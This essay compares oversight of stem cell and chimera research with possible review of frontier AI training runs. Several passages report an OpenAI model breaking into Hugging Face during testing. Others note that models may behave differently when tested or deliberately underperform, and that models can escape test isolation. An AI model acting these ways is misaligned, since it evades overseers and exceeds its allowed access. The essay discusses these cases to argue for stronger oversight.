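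*Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* (Lomax, Hall and Lo, 2007) gives two examples of questions beyond an IRB's mission or expertise: whether the science justifies using eggs and embryos to make new stem cell lines, and whether human stem cells transplanted into an animal's brain might give the animal human characteristics.

Conditions on federal grants could have filled the gap, but from 2001 the government funded work on only a limited set of embryonic stem cell lines. Josephine Johnston, a bioethicist who served on one of the oversight committees that followed, says in The Hastings Center's *Should We Change “Chimeric” Human-Animal Research?* that the National Academies stepped in to write guidelines for research the government was not funding. The Academies advised each institution to set up an embryonic stem cell research oversight (ESCRO) committee. In Relias Media's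 *Stem cell research needs separate oversight*, Jonathan Moreno, who co-chaired the group that wrote the guidelines, admits to some hesitation about "another bureaucratic oversight entity" but says that such new and controversial research justified the burden.

The guidelines were only recommendations, and Matthews and colleagues noted in 2021 that no general federal rule required local review of embryo research. Many institutions set up committees anyway, and the NIH created one for its own laboratories. Other institutions relied on their IRBs or animal committees, according to King and Perrin's *Ethical issues in stem cell research and therapy* (2014). Brown University's *Embryonic Stem Cell Research Oversight (ESCRO) Committee* describes a body that meets only when it has research to review.

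California went further. In November 2004 its voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years and created an agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), to spend it. Lomax and colleagues report that a CIRM working group recommended the Academies' guidelines as interim rules in July 2005, then held eight public meetings on permanent ones. The permanent rules, which took effect in November 2006, required a stem cell research oversight (SCRO) committee at each institution to review CIRM-funded work, and CIRM could investigate and punish violations.

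Some of these rules specified a result but left the method open. For example, egg donors had to show that they understood eight essential features of the research, but researchers could choose how to test this if their IRB agreed. CIRM expected better methods to emerge with experience. New York also required committee review for state-funded research.

### One proposal's path through review

Bernard Lo, who directed the medical ethics programme at the University of California, San Francisco, described one early case in *Learn start-up differences of SCRO committees and IRB* (2007). A scientist wanted to inject human stem cells into chicken embryos to see whether the cells would develop into normal human bone cells. Nobody could trace the cells to their donors, and the experiment could not harm any human participant, so an IRB would not normally have considered the problem it raised.

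Lo described only part of the review, but published guidelines show what else a committee would ask. Under the ISSCR's *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* (2025), reviewers first assess the scientific rationale, so here they would ask what the chicken embryos could reveal about human bone. They also check the researchers' expertise. For instance, a team that wants to derive new cell lines from human embryos should already have done similar work with animals. The proposal must discuss alternatives, such as growing the bone cells in a dish.

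Next, the committee would check the source of the cells, mainly to make sure that the donors had given proper consent. This was awkward at first because, as Greely (2006) points out in *Moving Human Embryonic Stem Cells from Legislature to Lab*, the Academies wanted an ESCRO committee to approve every new cell line before researchers made it. No such committee had existed before the guidelines, so none of the existing lines could comply. CIRM avoided some of this problem by accepting lines that certain other authorities, including the HFEA, had approved.

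At UCSF, a scientist on the committee raised the difficult question of how long the human cells would grow. A chicken embryo has recognisable limbs by day 12, and he did not want to see a human hand where a wing should be. Lo said that the committee "struggled with this concern", but he did not say what it decided. Lo thought that only someone who knew the science would have raised it.

A chicken with a human hand seems very unlikely, since a hand needs skin, muscle and nerves as well as bone. Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist who helped write the ISSCR's guidelines, recalls a similar worry about a sheep with a human face. He doubts this is possible, because human cells would have to form all three germ layers in the face and nowhere else. Still, a committee could address the worry about the hand simply by requiring the scientist to end the experiment before day 12.

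A committee can accept a proposal, reject it or require changes, as the University of Miami's policy (2019) allows. At UCSF, researchers proposed making stem cells from eggs that had failed to fertilise and embryos that had stopped developing in fertility clinics. The committee approved this but added safeguards. Consent forms had to mention each kind of donation separately. The embryologist who judged whether an embryo had failed could have no financial interest in stem cell research and would not know whether the embryo was going to be discarded. These two rules made it less likely that a healthy embryo would be judged to have failed because a laboratory wanted it.

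Approval also expires. Miami's committee reviews projects at least every three years, while NYU Grossman School of Medicine's *Embryonic Stem Cell Research Oversight* requires approval every year. When researchers transfer chimeric embryos to an animal's womb, the ISSCR wants them to work in stages. They must stop at set times to check how many human cells there are and where they have gone before they may let a pregnancy continue to birth.

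### Who sits on a committee

The ISSCR says that a review must include:

- scientists or doctors with relevant expertise, some of whom have no direct part in the research
- ethicists who can assess the justification for the work
- people who know the local law and policy
- community members whom the institution does not employ, and who are impartial and reasonably familiar with patients' needs and community standards

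Committees should add other experts, such as geneticists, when a proposal needs them. Members must disclose any conflict of interest, financial or otherwise, and the institution should remove or reduce it as far as possible.

These rules leave a good deal of power with insiders. Washington University's *Embryonic Stem Cell Research Oversight (ESCRO) Committee* lists members from the medical school's faculty and one unaffiliated member of the community. A biologist there may have to judge a colleague's work. Hiding the reviewers' identities is one way to reduce the pressure on them. When scientists at Oregon Health & Science University proposed editing the genes of human embryos, the university added two independent panels to its usual review and did not tell the research team who sat on them, according to *Limitations of gene editing assessments in human preimplantation embryos*.

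### How well did the committees work?

The best-known assessment of the committees is *Assessing ESCROs* (2013), by the Stanford law professor Henry Greely. He called them a remarkable experiment in research ethics and suspected that they had prevented abuses and kept research within the rules. But he suggested that it might be time to begin "moving toward a world without ESCROs" and to give their work to existing boards.

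CIRM's Geoffrey Lomax disagreed. In *CIRM Supporting a Remarkable Experiment in Research Ethics*, he says he knew of several cases in which committees had acted to bring research into line with CIRM's regulations. He also reports that other commentators wanted to keep the committees or at least their expertise. Two of them, from the University of California, San Diego, warned that solving past problems did not mean anyone had foreseen the next ones. Lomax worked for the agency that required the committees, so he had an interest in defending them, but Greely also thought they had done some good. He and Lomax disagreed mainly about whether a specialised committee was still worth the trouble once the research had become more familiar.

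Josephine Johnston, who served on one of these committees, gives a less flattering account. Her committee asked scientists whether an animal would produce human sperm, or whether human cells would make up much of its brain. She says it sometimes felt as if the members were asking "very sci fi questions" without a clear idea of the ethical concern behind them. Guidelines identified which experiments the committees should worry about without fully explaining why.

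In 2021 the National Academies called the wider system of oversight for chimeras and related research a "patchwork". A study by The Hastings Center, which Phys.org reported on in December 2022, found that the people overseeing chimera research worked in isolation from one another and told the public very little. One committee might check the donors' consent, another the animals' welfare and a third the use of stem cells, without anyone considering the experiment as a whole. The study recommended better communication between committees and a national mechanism for their members.

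The National Academies also found "very little information about how these committees function at different institutions". No published survey appears to show how often the committees refused proposals or demanded changes, or how long their reviews took. No one seems to have counted the projects that scientists dropped or moved elsewhere because of the committees.

Refusal counts would help, but they would be hard to interpret. Suppose two committees each approve all 50 proposals they receive. At one university, scientists consulted the committee early and abandoned their ten worst ideas, while at the other, the members barely read the forms. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare early drafts with approved protocols, and approved protocols with what laboratories did. Without such studies, the case for the committees rests on plausible examples and the opinions of people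 who know them well.

### What AI companies have instead

The leading AI companies review their models internally, but their reviewers have less power than an ESCRO committee. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision. Google DeepMind's process is closer to ESCRO review because an internal body must approve a broad release. But that body approves only the release, and its members work for the company.

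On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical and summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

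The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies accepted in early December:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
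| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

One purpose of the controls is to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This is a sensible priority after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test. But Stan points out that the auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work.

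An auditor could still be an improvement. Washington University's committee has one outside member, while an audit firm could keep a whole team inside an AI company. But auditors normally check whether a company follows its own controls, whereas an ESCRO committee asks whether an experiment should happen at all. A company with excellent controls could pass its audit and then begin a training run that most outside experts would consider reckless, and none of the dated commitments requires it to get anyone's permission first.

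The companies also hire their own auditors. An auditor who hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, the kind of financial conflict that the ISSCR tells committees to disclose and minimise. UCSF's rule for embryologists would be worth copying. The person who decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold should not own shares in the company or receive a bonus when the model ships.

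### What would a training protocol contain?

A committee needs a document to review. A stem cell protocol describes an experiment in enough detail for other scientists to judge it, and an AI developer could describe a planned training run in much the same way.

| Part of the protocol | Stem cell experiment | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the experiment could reveal | What the model is for and which abilities the developer expects |
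| Expertise | The team's experience with similar cells and embryos | The developer's record of testing, securing and monitoring similar models |
| Alternatives | Whether animal cells or a simpler method would do | Whether a smaller or more specialised model would do |
| Source | Where the cells came from and what the donors agreed to | Where the training data came from, and any earlier model that the run builds on |
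| Stopping points | When researchers will pause to examine the embryo | When the developer will pause to run capability evaluations |
| Renewal | A new review after a fixed period or a change of plan | A new review if the developer adds compute, tools or another kind of training |

The list of expected abilities would be the hardest part to write, because developers cannot predict them well. Chimera researchers similarly cannot be sure where injected cells will go, and the ISSCR's answer is to approve the work in stages, which would also suit AI.

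Suppose a developer plans to use 10^27 FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days. A committee could require pauses when the run had used 10, 30 and 60 per cent of that compute, which would be after 10, 30 and 60 days of training. If each round of tests and review took a week, the run would finish three weeks late. The developer could save time by continuing to train during each review, but the model the committee studied would then be a week out of date by the end of the review.

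However, a protocol for one training run would miss a good deal. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) notes that developers update their models almost weekly, and that large-scale reinforcement learning after the main training run can greatly improve a model's reasoning. He argues that regulators should oversee the company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally, instead of the model.

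Stem cell rules have had the same weakness. Greely warned in 2006 that they applied to specific things, such as embryos and cell lines, and that new techniques might produce something outside the definitions. For example, Britain's 1990 ban on human cloning covered a different method from the one scientists used to clone Dolly the sheep in 1996.

Ball's argument is a good reason to review companies as well as training runs. The runs still need review because a laboratory with impeccable records can propose a bad experiment. A committee could examine a company's security, testing and monitoring once a year and let routine updates proceed under that approval. It would require a separate protocol only for an unusually large run, a new training method, or work that might bring a model near a capability threshold. Few companies build frontier models, so the number of full reviews should be manageable.

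### Who could review it?

The scientist at UCSF could question the chicken experiment because he knew how chicken embryos develop, which anyone can learn from a textbook. But much of what a reviewer would need to know about a frontier training run is secret, and many of the people who understand such runs best work for the company proposing the run or for one of its rivals. A rival's engineer would have an interest in delaying the project or learning from it.

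Ball adds that AI companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly, and suggests that a government body or private organisation could act as an intermediary. Under his proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that met the standard would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

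Competition between these bodies might produce better methods, but it might also reward the most lenient ones. Ball includes safeguards against this. A harder problem is that the scheme is voluntary, so the company that most needs a reviewer may prefer to risk the lawsuits.

Some outside groups, including METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, already have the necessary skills. METR's October assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders deep access when it wants to. But METR had no power to stop anything, and the public never saw much of its best evidence. A review committee would need a right to see the protocol and the test results, even if it had to keep them confidential.

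Lay members have a place on an AI oversight committee because deciding whether to train a dangerous model includes deciding how much risk to other people is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority to do that. Lo wanted members from outside UCSF so that the committee would "not lose sight of what the public thinks". Outside members could do the same for AI if the experts explained the risks plainly and the outsiders had real votes, though a single lay member among a dozen employees would change very little.

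AI oversight committees would also need more independence than stem cell committees did. A university loses little by refusing one chimera experiment, but an AI company may have spent a large share of its money preparing for its next model, and everyone on an internal committee would know it. A committee with mostly internal members may have been adequate for stem cell research, but it would be a poor choice for overseeing a frontier training run.

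### Before training or before release?

Stem cell committees normally approve experiments before they begin. The main exception was work that had started before the committee existed, which Miami gave researchers a year to submit. In AI, outside review usually comes much later. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a US scheme from the summer of 2026 under which companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. By then the company has already built and paid for the model, and may have used it internally for months.

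Testing before release makes sense if the main danger is that customers will misuse a model. It comes too late if the model can do harm during development, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. It also comes too late for automated research, because a company could use a model to build its successor without ever releasing it.

The best argument for waiting to review a model until it is trained is that reviewers can then test it rather than rely on forecasts. A committee with only forecasts might refuse harmless work or approve almost anything. Reviewing in stages mostly avoids this problem. Before training, the committee would examine the developer's security, monitoring and stopping points, which it can assess without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do. It would then review test results at each pause in training, and review the model again before release.

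Other countries' rules offer a model for who could make these decisions. According to the National Academies, Canada requires approval from both a local ethics board and a national stem cell committee before researchers graft human pluripotent stem cells into animals. Japan has required local and national review for chimeric embryo research since 2019. For AI, a company's own committee could handle routine work, and a national committee could review the few training runs that might approach a capability threshold. The national committee would see every domestic developer's plans, so it could notice when one company proposed something that the others had judged too dangerous.

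## How are chimera experiments sorted, and could AI research be?

The ISSCR sorts stem cell experiments into review categories, from routine work that needs no special review to work that nobody should do, so that oversight committees do not spend most of their time on experiments that worry nobody. Researchers can usually tell which category an experiment belongs in before they start, because the categories depend mainly on what they plan to do. AI capability thresholds depend instead on what a model can do once it exists, so the category of a training run would be a poor guide to how dangerous the finished model will be. A regulator could still sort some AI work in advance, especially steps that a developer cannot undo.

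### The five categories

The categories now in force come from ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025).

| Category | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, exempt | Only the reviews that any laboratory work needs | Transplanting human stem cells into a mouse after birth |
| 1B, reportable | A report to the oversight committee, which normally takes no further action | Putting human pluripotent stem cells into a pig embryo and growing it only in a dish |
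| 2, reviewed | A specialised committee's approval before work starts | Transferring that pig embryo to a sow's womb, or growing a human embryo for up to 14 days |
| 3A, not permitted now | Waiting until people resolve the safety and ethical problems | Starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited human embryo |
| 3B, prohibited | Not doing it | Transferring a chimeric embryo to the womb of a woman or an ape, or breeding chimeras whose human cells could form eggs or sperm |

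The same pig embryo with human cells belongs to category 1B if it stays in a dish, category 2 if it is transferred to a sow, and category 3B if it is transferred to a woman. Researchers always know in advance where the embryo will go, so two committees working independently should put the same proposal in the same category.

Under Category 2, researchers also need a compelling reason to use embryos, and they must use as few as possible. They may not use apes, and they may put human cells into monkey embryos only if species more distant from humans would not answer the question.

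Sorting by procedure produces some odd results. A team needs full approval to keep a human embryo in a dish for three days. But it only has to report an experiment that puts human cells into a monkey embryo and grows it in a dish for three weeks, provided the experiment takes no longer than its purpose requires.

The list also has gaps. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment in which another team injected blood-forming cells grown from human embryonic stem cells into the blood vessels of chicken embryos and left them there for up to 14 days. Category 1A covers transplants into animals after birth, 1B covers mammalian embryos in a dish, and 2 covers embryos in a womb. A chicken embryo in its egg fits none of these, so a committee would have to classify the experiment by analogy.

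### How the list changed

The National Academies wrote an early system for sorting chimera experiments in 2005. Greely reports that it banned putting human embryonic stem cells into the blastocysts of non-human primates and breeding any animal that had received such cells. Every other experiment that put these cells into animals needed a committee's review, and the Academies advised particular caution about experiments involving animal brains.

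The ISSCR's first guidelines, in 2006, used three categories: work that existing boards could handle, work that needed a specialised committee, and work that nobody should pursue. It kept this structure in 2016. According to Frati, Scopetti and colleagues (2017), in *Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation*, that version exempted the reprogramming of adult cells from specialised review as long as the work created no embryos and raised no similarly sensitive issues. It supported editing the genes of embryos for basic research but forbade using the edited embryos for reproduction. In 2021 the ISSCR split the lowest and highest categories in two, making the present five.

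Several bans became narrower. A laboratory that puts human cells into a monkey blastocyst in a dish now only has to report it. The Academies' ban on breeding covered every animal that had received human embryonic stem cells, while the present ban applies only if the human cells could form eggs or sperm and the chimeras would mate with each other. Growing human embryos past 14 days, which the ISSCR stopped prohibiting in 2021, now appears in none of the five categories.

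In 2006 Greely warned that if researchers abandoned the primitive streak limit, critics could say that researchers would never keep to an ethical line once it became inconvenient. The history of the categories gives those critics some support. But if the categories had never changed, their mistakes would have remained, and the ISSCR has also added bans, such as the one on growing embryo models to viability.

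Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences published a different scheme in 2011, for animals containing human material. It also had three categories:

1. Most experiments raised no new issues, and the ordinary rules for animal research were enough.
2. A few needed extra scrutiny by a national body of experts. These included experiments that might make an animal's brain work more like a human one, produce human eggs or sperm in an animal, or give it a noticeably human appearance or behaviour.
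3. A very small number should not go ahead for the time being. They included breeding animals that might conceive a human embryo, and growing an embryo of mixed human and primate cells past 14 days or the primitive streak.

The British scheme relies much more on results. Researchers have to predict whether an experiment might give a mouse human-like behaviour, and other scientists may disagree, whereas the ISSCR's question about whether anyone will transfer the embryo to a womb has a definite answer. The British approach more directly addresses what people fear, but it is harder to apply consistently, which may be why the academy wanted a single national body to decide these cases.

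### "Not now" and "never"

Before 2021, the ISSCR had a single category for forbidden research, which included both making babies from gene-edited embryos and breeding chimeras that have human eggs or sperm. It forbade them for different reasons. Gene editing might one day let a couple have a healthy child who is genetically their own, but nobody can yet do it safely. Few scientists can think of a good reason to let two chimeras conceive a human embryo.

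Category 3A is for work that is "currently unsafe or raise[s] unresolved ethical issues" but could have a valid purpose later. For example, the ISSCR forbids using eggs or sperm made from stem cells to start a pregnancy. It says this might become desirable for people left infertile by cancer treatment in childhood, if someone resolves the safety, policy and regulatory problems. A scientist who wants the ban lifted knows roughly which problems to solve.

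Category 3B has no such conditions. It covers experiments that, by broad international consensus, "lack a compelling scientific rationale or are widely considered to be unethical". Better technique would not lift the ban, because safety is not the main objection. Calling the ban permanent would still be a slight exaggeration, since a consensus can change. The ISSCR puts all its chimera bans in 3B rather than 3A.

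OpenAI's instruction to halt until it has specified safeguards for the Critical level resembles 3A, but there is an important difference in who can lift the ban. An experiment stays in 3A until the ISSCR revises its guidelines, even if the scientist decides that the problems are solved. OpenAI both writes the missing standard and decides whether it has met it.

None of the three leading companies has a threshold that works like 3B. A company could write one if it could name something it would refuse to build even with perfect safeguards.

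### Three experiments, sorted

Jun Wu and colleagues' 2017 pig experiment would be in category 2 today. The team injected reprogrammed human stem cells into pig embryos and transferred 2,075 of the embryos to 41 sows, 18 of which became pregnant. After three to four weeks, they collected 186 embryos, about 9 per cent of those transferred. They estimated that there was about one human cell per 100,000 pig cells.

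Tao Tan and colleagues, the US and Chinese team that made human-monkey embryos, grew them entirely in dishes. They injected 25 human stem cells into each monkey embryo six days after fertilisation, and a day later they found human cells in 132 embryos. After ten days 103 were still developing, and by day 19 only three were alive. Human cells made up a much larger share of these embryos than of Wu's.

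Three respected bodies looked at much the same science, but their rules for Tan's experiment range from requiring a report to banning it. The present ISSCR guidelines put it in category 1B, which requires a report, because nobody transferred the embryos to a womb. The British scheme of 2011 would probably forbid it, because some of the embryos contained both human and primate cells and lived past 14 days. The British academy allowed an exception if researchers had persuasive evidence that the human cells would not cause sensitive changes in a fetus. The National Academies' 2005 list would have banned the experiment outright if the team had used embryonic stem cells.

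In 2023 Wang and colleagues grew part-human kidneys in pig embryos by blastocyst complementation. They disabled two genes that a pig needs to form kidneys and altered the human cells to help them survive among pig cells. Then they transferred 1,820 embryos to 13 sows, ended the pregnancies after 25 or 28 days and examined five embryos. Human cells made up 50 to 60 per cent of the early kidneys. The team found very few human cells in the brain and spinal cord, and none in the ridge of tissue that later forms the ovaries or testes.

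Wang's experiment and Wu's both belong in category 2 because both teams put human stem cells into a pig embryo and the embryo into a sow. Human cells were almost absent from Wu's pigs but made up more than half of an organ in Wang's, because the technique had become much more effective. Thomas and colleagues want to develop human stem cells from an even earlier state that would contribute still more to an animal embryo. If they succeed, an experiment that a committee approved partly because it expected few human cells could produce many.

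### Gestation in steps

The ISSCR requires researchers to make staged checks before they let a later pregnancy run longer. A chimeric pregnancy must last no longer than its scientific aim requires, and the ISSCR wants researchers to target the human cells to one organ or region. Blastocyst complementation helps with this, but the ISSCR warns that it may not keep human cells out of the rest of the animal.

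Wang's team stopped its experiment about a quarter of the way through a pig's pregnancy, which lasts nearly four months. A cautious approach might be to stop the next experiments at day 40, then day 60, and to consider a birth only if the brain and reproductive organs still contained almost no human cells.

Each stop ends the pregnancy, because researchers have to cut up the embryo to locate all its human cells. To go further, they have to start again with new embryos and assume that these will develop like the old ones. Wang's team examined only five embryos, which is weak evidence for that assumption. Even if none of the five had human cells in the tissue that forms the ovaries or testes, nearly half of all such embryos might. If the true rate were 45 per cent, the chance of finding none in five would be 0.55^5, or about 5 per cent.

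Another 20 clean embryos would lower that figure from 45 per cent to about 11 per cent. Checking that thoroughly is possible in principle, but if it takes 1,820 transfers to get five embryos worth examining, the team would need about 7,280 more transfers to get 20.

AI developers have an advantage here because they can save a copy of a half-trained model, run thousands of tests on it, and then continue training the same model. They do not have to destroy it or assume that the next one will be similar. But a model may behave differently when it is being tested, and some models can deliberately do badly without being caught. Researchers do not have this problem when they examine an embryo's cells under a microscope.

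### Procedures come before results

The ISSCR can sort experiments by procedure because embryology puts firm limits on what a procedure can produce. If nobody transfers a chimeric embryo to a womb, no chimeric animal will be born. Reviewers can tell this without knowing how many human cells the embryo contains or how well they have mixed with the animal's own. The rule might be too strict or too loose, but an experiment in 1B is very unlikely to produce a live animal unexpectedly.

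The procedure for training an AI model doesn't set such a firm limit on what the model can do. Two developers could use the same amount of compute and very similar training plans, and one of the models might still be much better at finding software flaws. A developer learns how good its model is at this by testing it after most of the training is over.

Training compute is the main indicator of a model's ability that a regulator can know in advance. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose treating any model with a very large training run as potentially dangerous, without assuming that a model with a small one is safe. This is sensible because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

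Toh and Jain sort AI systems into three tiers to decide who may use them. Tier 1 systems are meant for education, and anyone could download them. Researchers and businesses would use tier 2 systems, and would register to use the more capable ones. Tier 3 systems are at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations could use them, and nobody could download them. A system goes into the highest tier indicated by any one of its capability, autonomy, area of use or declared purpose, so a company could not get a frontier model into tier 1 by calling it a teaching aid.

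Autonomy is the most useful of these measures for a comparison with chimeras, because developers partly choose it. Toh and Jain's scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers questions, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it runs. A company can use the same finished model at level 1, where a person confirms its actions, or at level 3, where it acts alone for long periods. A committee can review this choice beforehand, just as it can review whether a chimera experiment takes place in a dish or a womb.

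### An illustrative table for AI

The following table applies the ISSCR's five categories to AI development. It is only an illustration, and no company or government uses it.

| Category | AI development activity (illustrative) | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, exempt | Training a small model for one narrow task, such as reading X-rays | The company's ordinary checks |
| 1B, reportable | Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities on computers with no connection to the internet | A report to an outside reviewer |
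| 2, reviewed | Training a frontier model with more compute than the developer has ever used | Approval before training, then pauses for tests at set points |
| 3A, not permitted now | Letting a frontier model design and train its successor without a person approving each step | Waiting until outside reviewers accept a way of controlling the process |
| 3B, prohibited | Releasing a model built to spread across other people's computers and resist removal | Not doing it |

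The last row forbids releasing such a model but allows studying one, much as biologists may grow an embryo model but may not transfer it to a womb. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave so that they can learn how to detect the misbehavior.

The table would fail in some real cases. OpenAI's Astra would have been in category 2 if it counted as a larger training run. A committee would then have seen the plans and could have asked for pauses. But the committee could not have known from the category that Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI found that out through tests and expert attacks, so most of the protection would have come from the pauses rather than the sorting.

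The break-in at Hugging Face is a worse failure. It happened while OpenAI was testing a model, which seems to fit category 1B, where a company would only have to submit a report. That category is safe only if the test computers are isolated and the company has judged the model's abilities correctly, and OpenAI had underestimated what its model could do. Unlike a chimeric embryo in a dish, an AI model may be able to escape, so a test of a powerful new model should probably be in category 2, at least until someone outside the company has checked the isolation.

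A third problem comes from models that people can download. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. The procedure looks like category 1A because it was a small adjustment, but it produced a model without its safeguards. A regulator could say that a modified model stays in the highest category of the model it came from, but nobody could enforce this against thousands of people working on their own machines. A review could therefore help only before the original developer publishes the parameters.

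Category 3A would be hard to apply for a different reason. Biologists transfer an embryo to a womb on a particular day, but a company may hand over its research to AI gradually, with no single step that is clearly the forbidden one. Its models might first write some of the code, then suggest experiments, then run them overnight, while the staff approve more and more of the work without reading it closely.

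Someone must also be able to judge the results. In August 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models had reached dangerous levels. Bilge works for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and OpenAI still assessed Astra against its thresholds in the following weeks. But a category that depends on testers' findings is only as reliable as the testers, and a company can reorganise them whenever it likes.

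The table works best for acts that happen at a definite time and are hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's parameters or connecting it to the internet with permission to act alone. A developer knows when it is about to do these things, and an inspector could check whether the developer had approval. For training, the category can at most determine how closely reviewers should watch.

### A bill that bans traits

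In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, where it has not become law. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, as well as systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

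Parts of the bill resemble the ISSCR's categories. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, much as category 3A disallows research for now. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, developers would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release. These requirements are close to category 2. The ban on superintelligence is permanent, like category 3B.

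The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and they include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had any one of these, even inside a company, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

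Sanders calls it "irresponsible" to let the industry's leaders build more advanced systems when they admit they are losing control. He compares the possible damage to Chernobyl or a pandemic. Casar says no other industry sets its own limits by how much risk it is willing to take. He adds that the bill would not pause all AI. Some people who build these systems agree with the sponsors. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who thinks "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the present course. A researcher on OpenAI's safety staff also supports the bill.

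The case for banning precursors is that if superintelligence might be impossible to control, a law that takes effect only after someone has built it comes too late. The sponsors need an earlier warning sign, and a model that can automate AI research is a reasonable one.

In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weak by itself, because Category 3B also forbids experiments before they hurt anyone, and few people would wait for two chimeras to conceive a human embryo before banning such breeding.

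Schlangen's point about today's models is much stronger. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list, so by the sponsors' account the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. The list also includes deceiving people, which, read literally, could cover even a modest chatbot that can write a convincing lie. Supporters who want to stop frontier AI altogether may welcome this, but it is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would leave other AI alone and with his hopes for medical breakthroughs.

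Category 3B avoids this problem because it bans acts. The ISSCR forbids breeding an animal that has human eggs or sperm, but not possessing one, and says that such an animal is not a significant ethical concern in itself. If the ISSCR had banned every embryo with a characteristic that "could lead to" a human-like animal, it would have ended most of the research that its other categories permit, including Wu's and Wang's.

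People also know whether they have committed an act. Greely describes a bill by Senator Sam Brownback that would have made it a crime to transfer a human nucleus into an animal's egg. A scientist could not do this by accident, but an AI developer could train a model for ordinary office work and discover months later that it had a forbidden trait. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. If they covered only deliberate ones, a company could protect itself by not testing its models.

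When a law bans specific acts, people can find another way to the same result. Canada's 2004 law, as Greely summarises it, defined a forbidden chimera partly as a human embryo with an animal cell in it. Wu and Tan made animal embryos with human cells in them, which do not match that description. The sponsors of the AI bill wanted to avoid such gaps, and a list of traits does cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

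A list of traits could still work if models with those traits triggered review instead of prison sentences. A developer would then need an outside committee's approval before using a model to speed up AI research, and a model that can deceive people would need tests of whether it does. A few acts could remain crimes, as in category 3B, but those bans would need the broad agreement that the ISSCR requires, which the current bill lacks. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but even it called for "a more measured approach".

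In an interview released on 11 November, Casar suggested a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He called it an important priority for the new Congress and one that some Republicans might support. Schlangen points out that the September bill uses this term once and never defines it. A narrower law could ban a specific act, such as starting a training run that an AI designed and no person approved. The law would also have to define how much review counts as approval, or a company could comply by having one engineer sign off on a run after barely looking at it.

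## How do reviewers watch for human-like minds in animals, and is testing AI similar?

Sorting experiments by procedure works poorly when researchers put human cells into an animal's brain. The surgery is the same whether the cells die, act like mouse cells or change how the animal thinks, and the outcome isn't clear until the animal has grown. Reviewers therefore have to watch the animals. The usual advice is to proceed in small steps, compare the animals with ordinary ones, and pause if they differ. AI developers test their models in a broadly similar way, but a model, unlike a mouse, may detect a test and perform below its ability.

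### The human neuron mouse

Irving Weissman's proposal for a mouse experiment led to the first detailed advice. He wanted to study human neurons and their diseases in a living brain, using a strain of mice whose own neurons die around the time of birth. If he injected human neural stem cells into the fetuses shortly before those neurons died, human neurons might replace them. The mouse would still supply the brain's other cells.

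Weissman asked Henry Greely for an opinion before trying this, and Greely formed a small group at Stanford to consider it. In *Thinking About the Human Neuron Mouse* (2007), the group concluded that the experiment could go ahead under certain conditions. The group thought human-like awareness was very unlikely, partly because a mouse's brain is so small. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse's 70 million.

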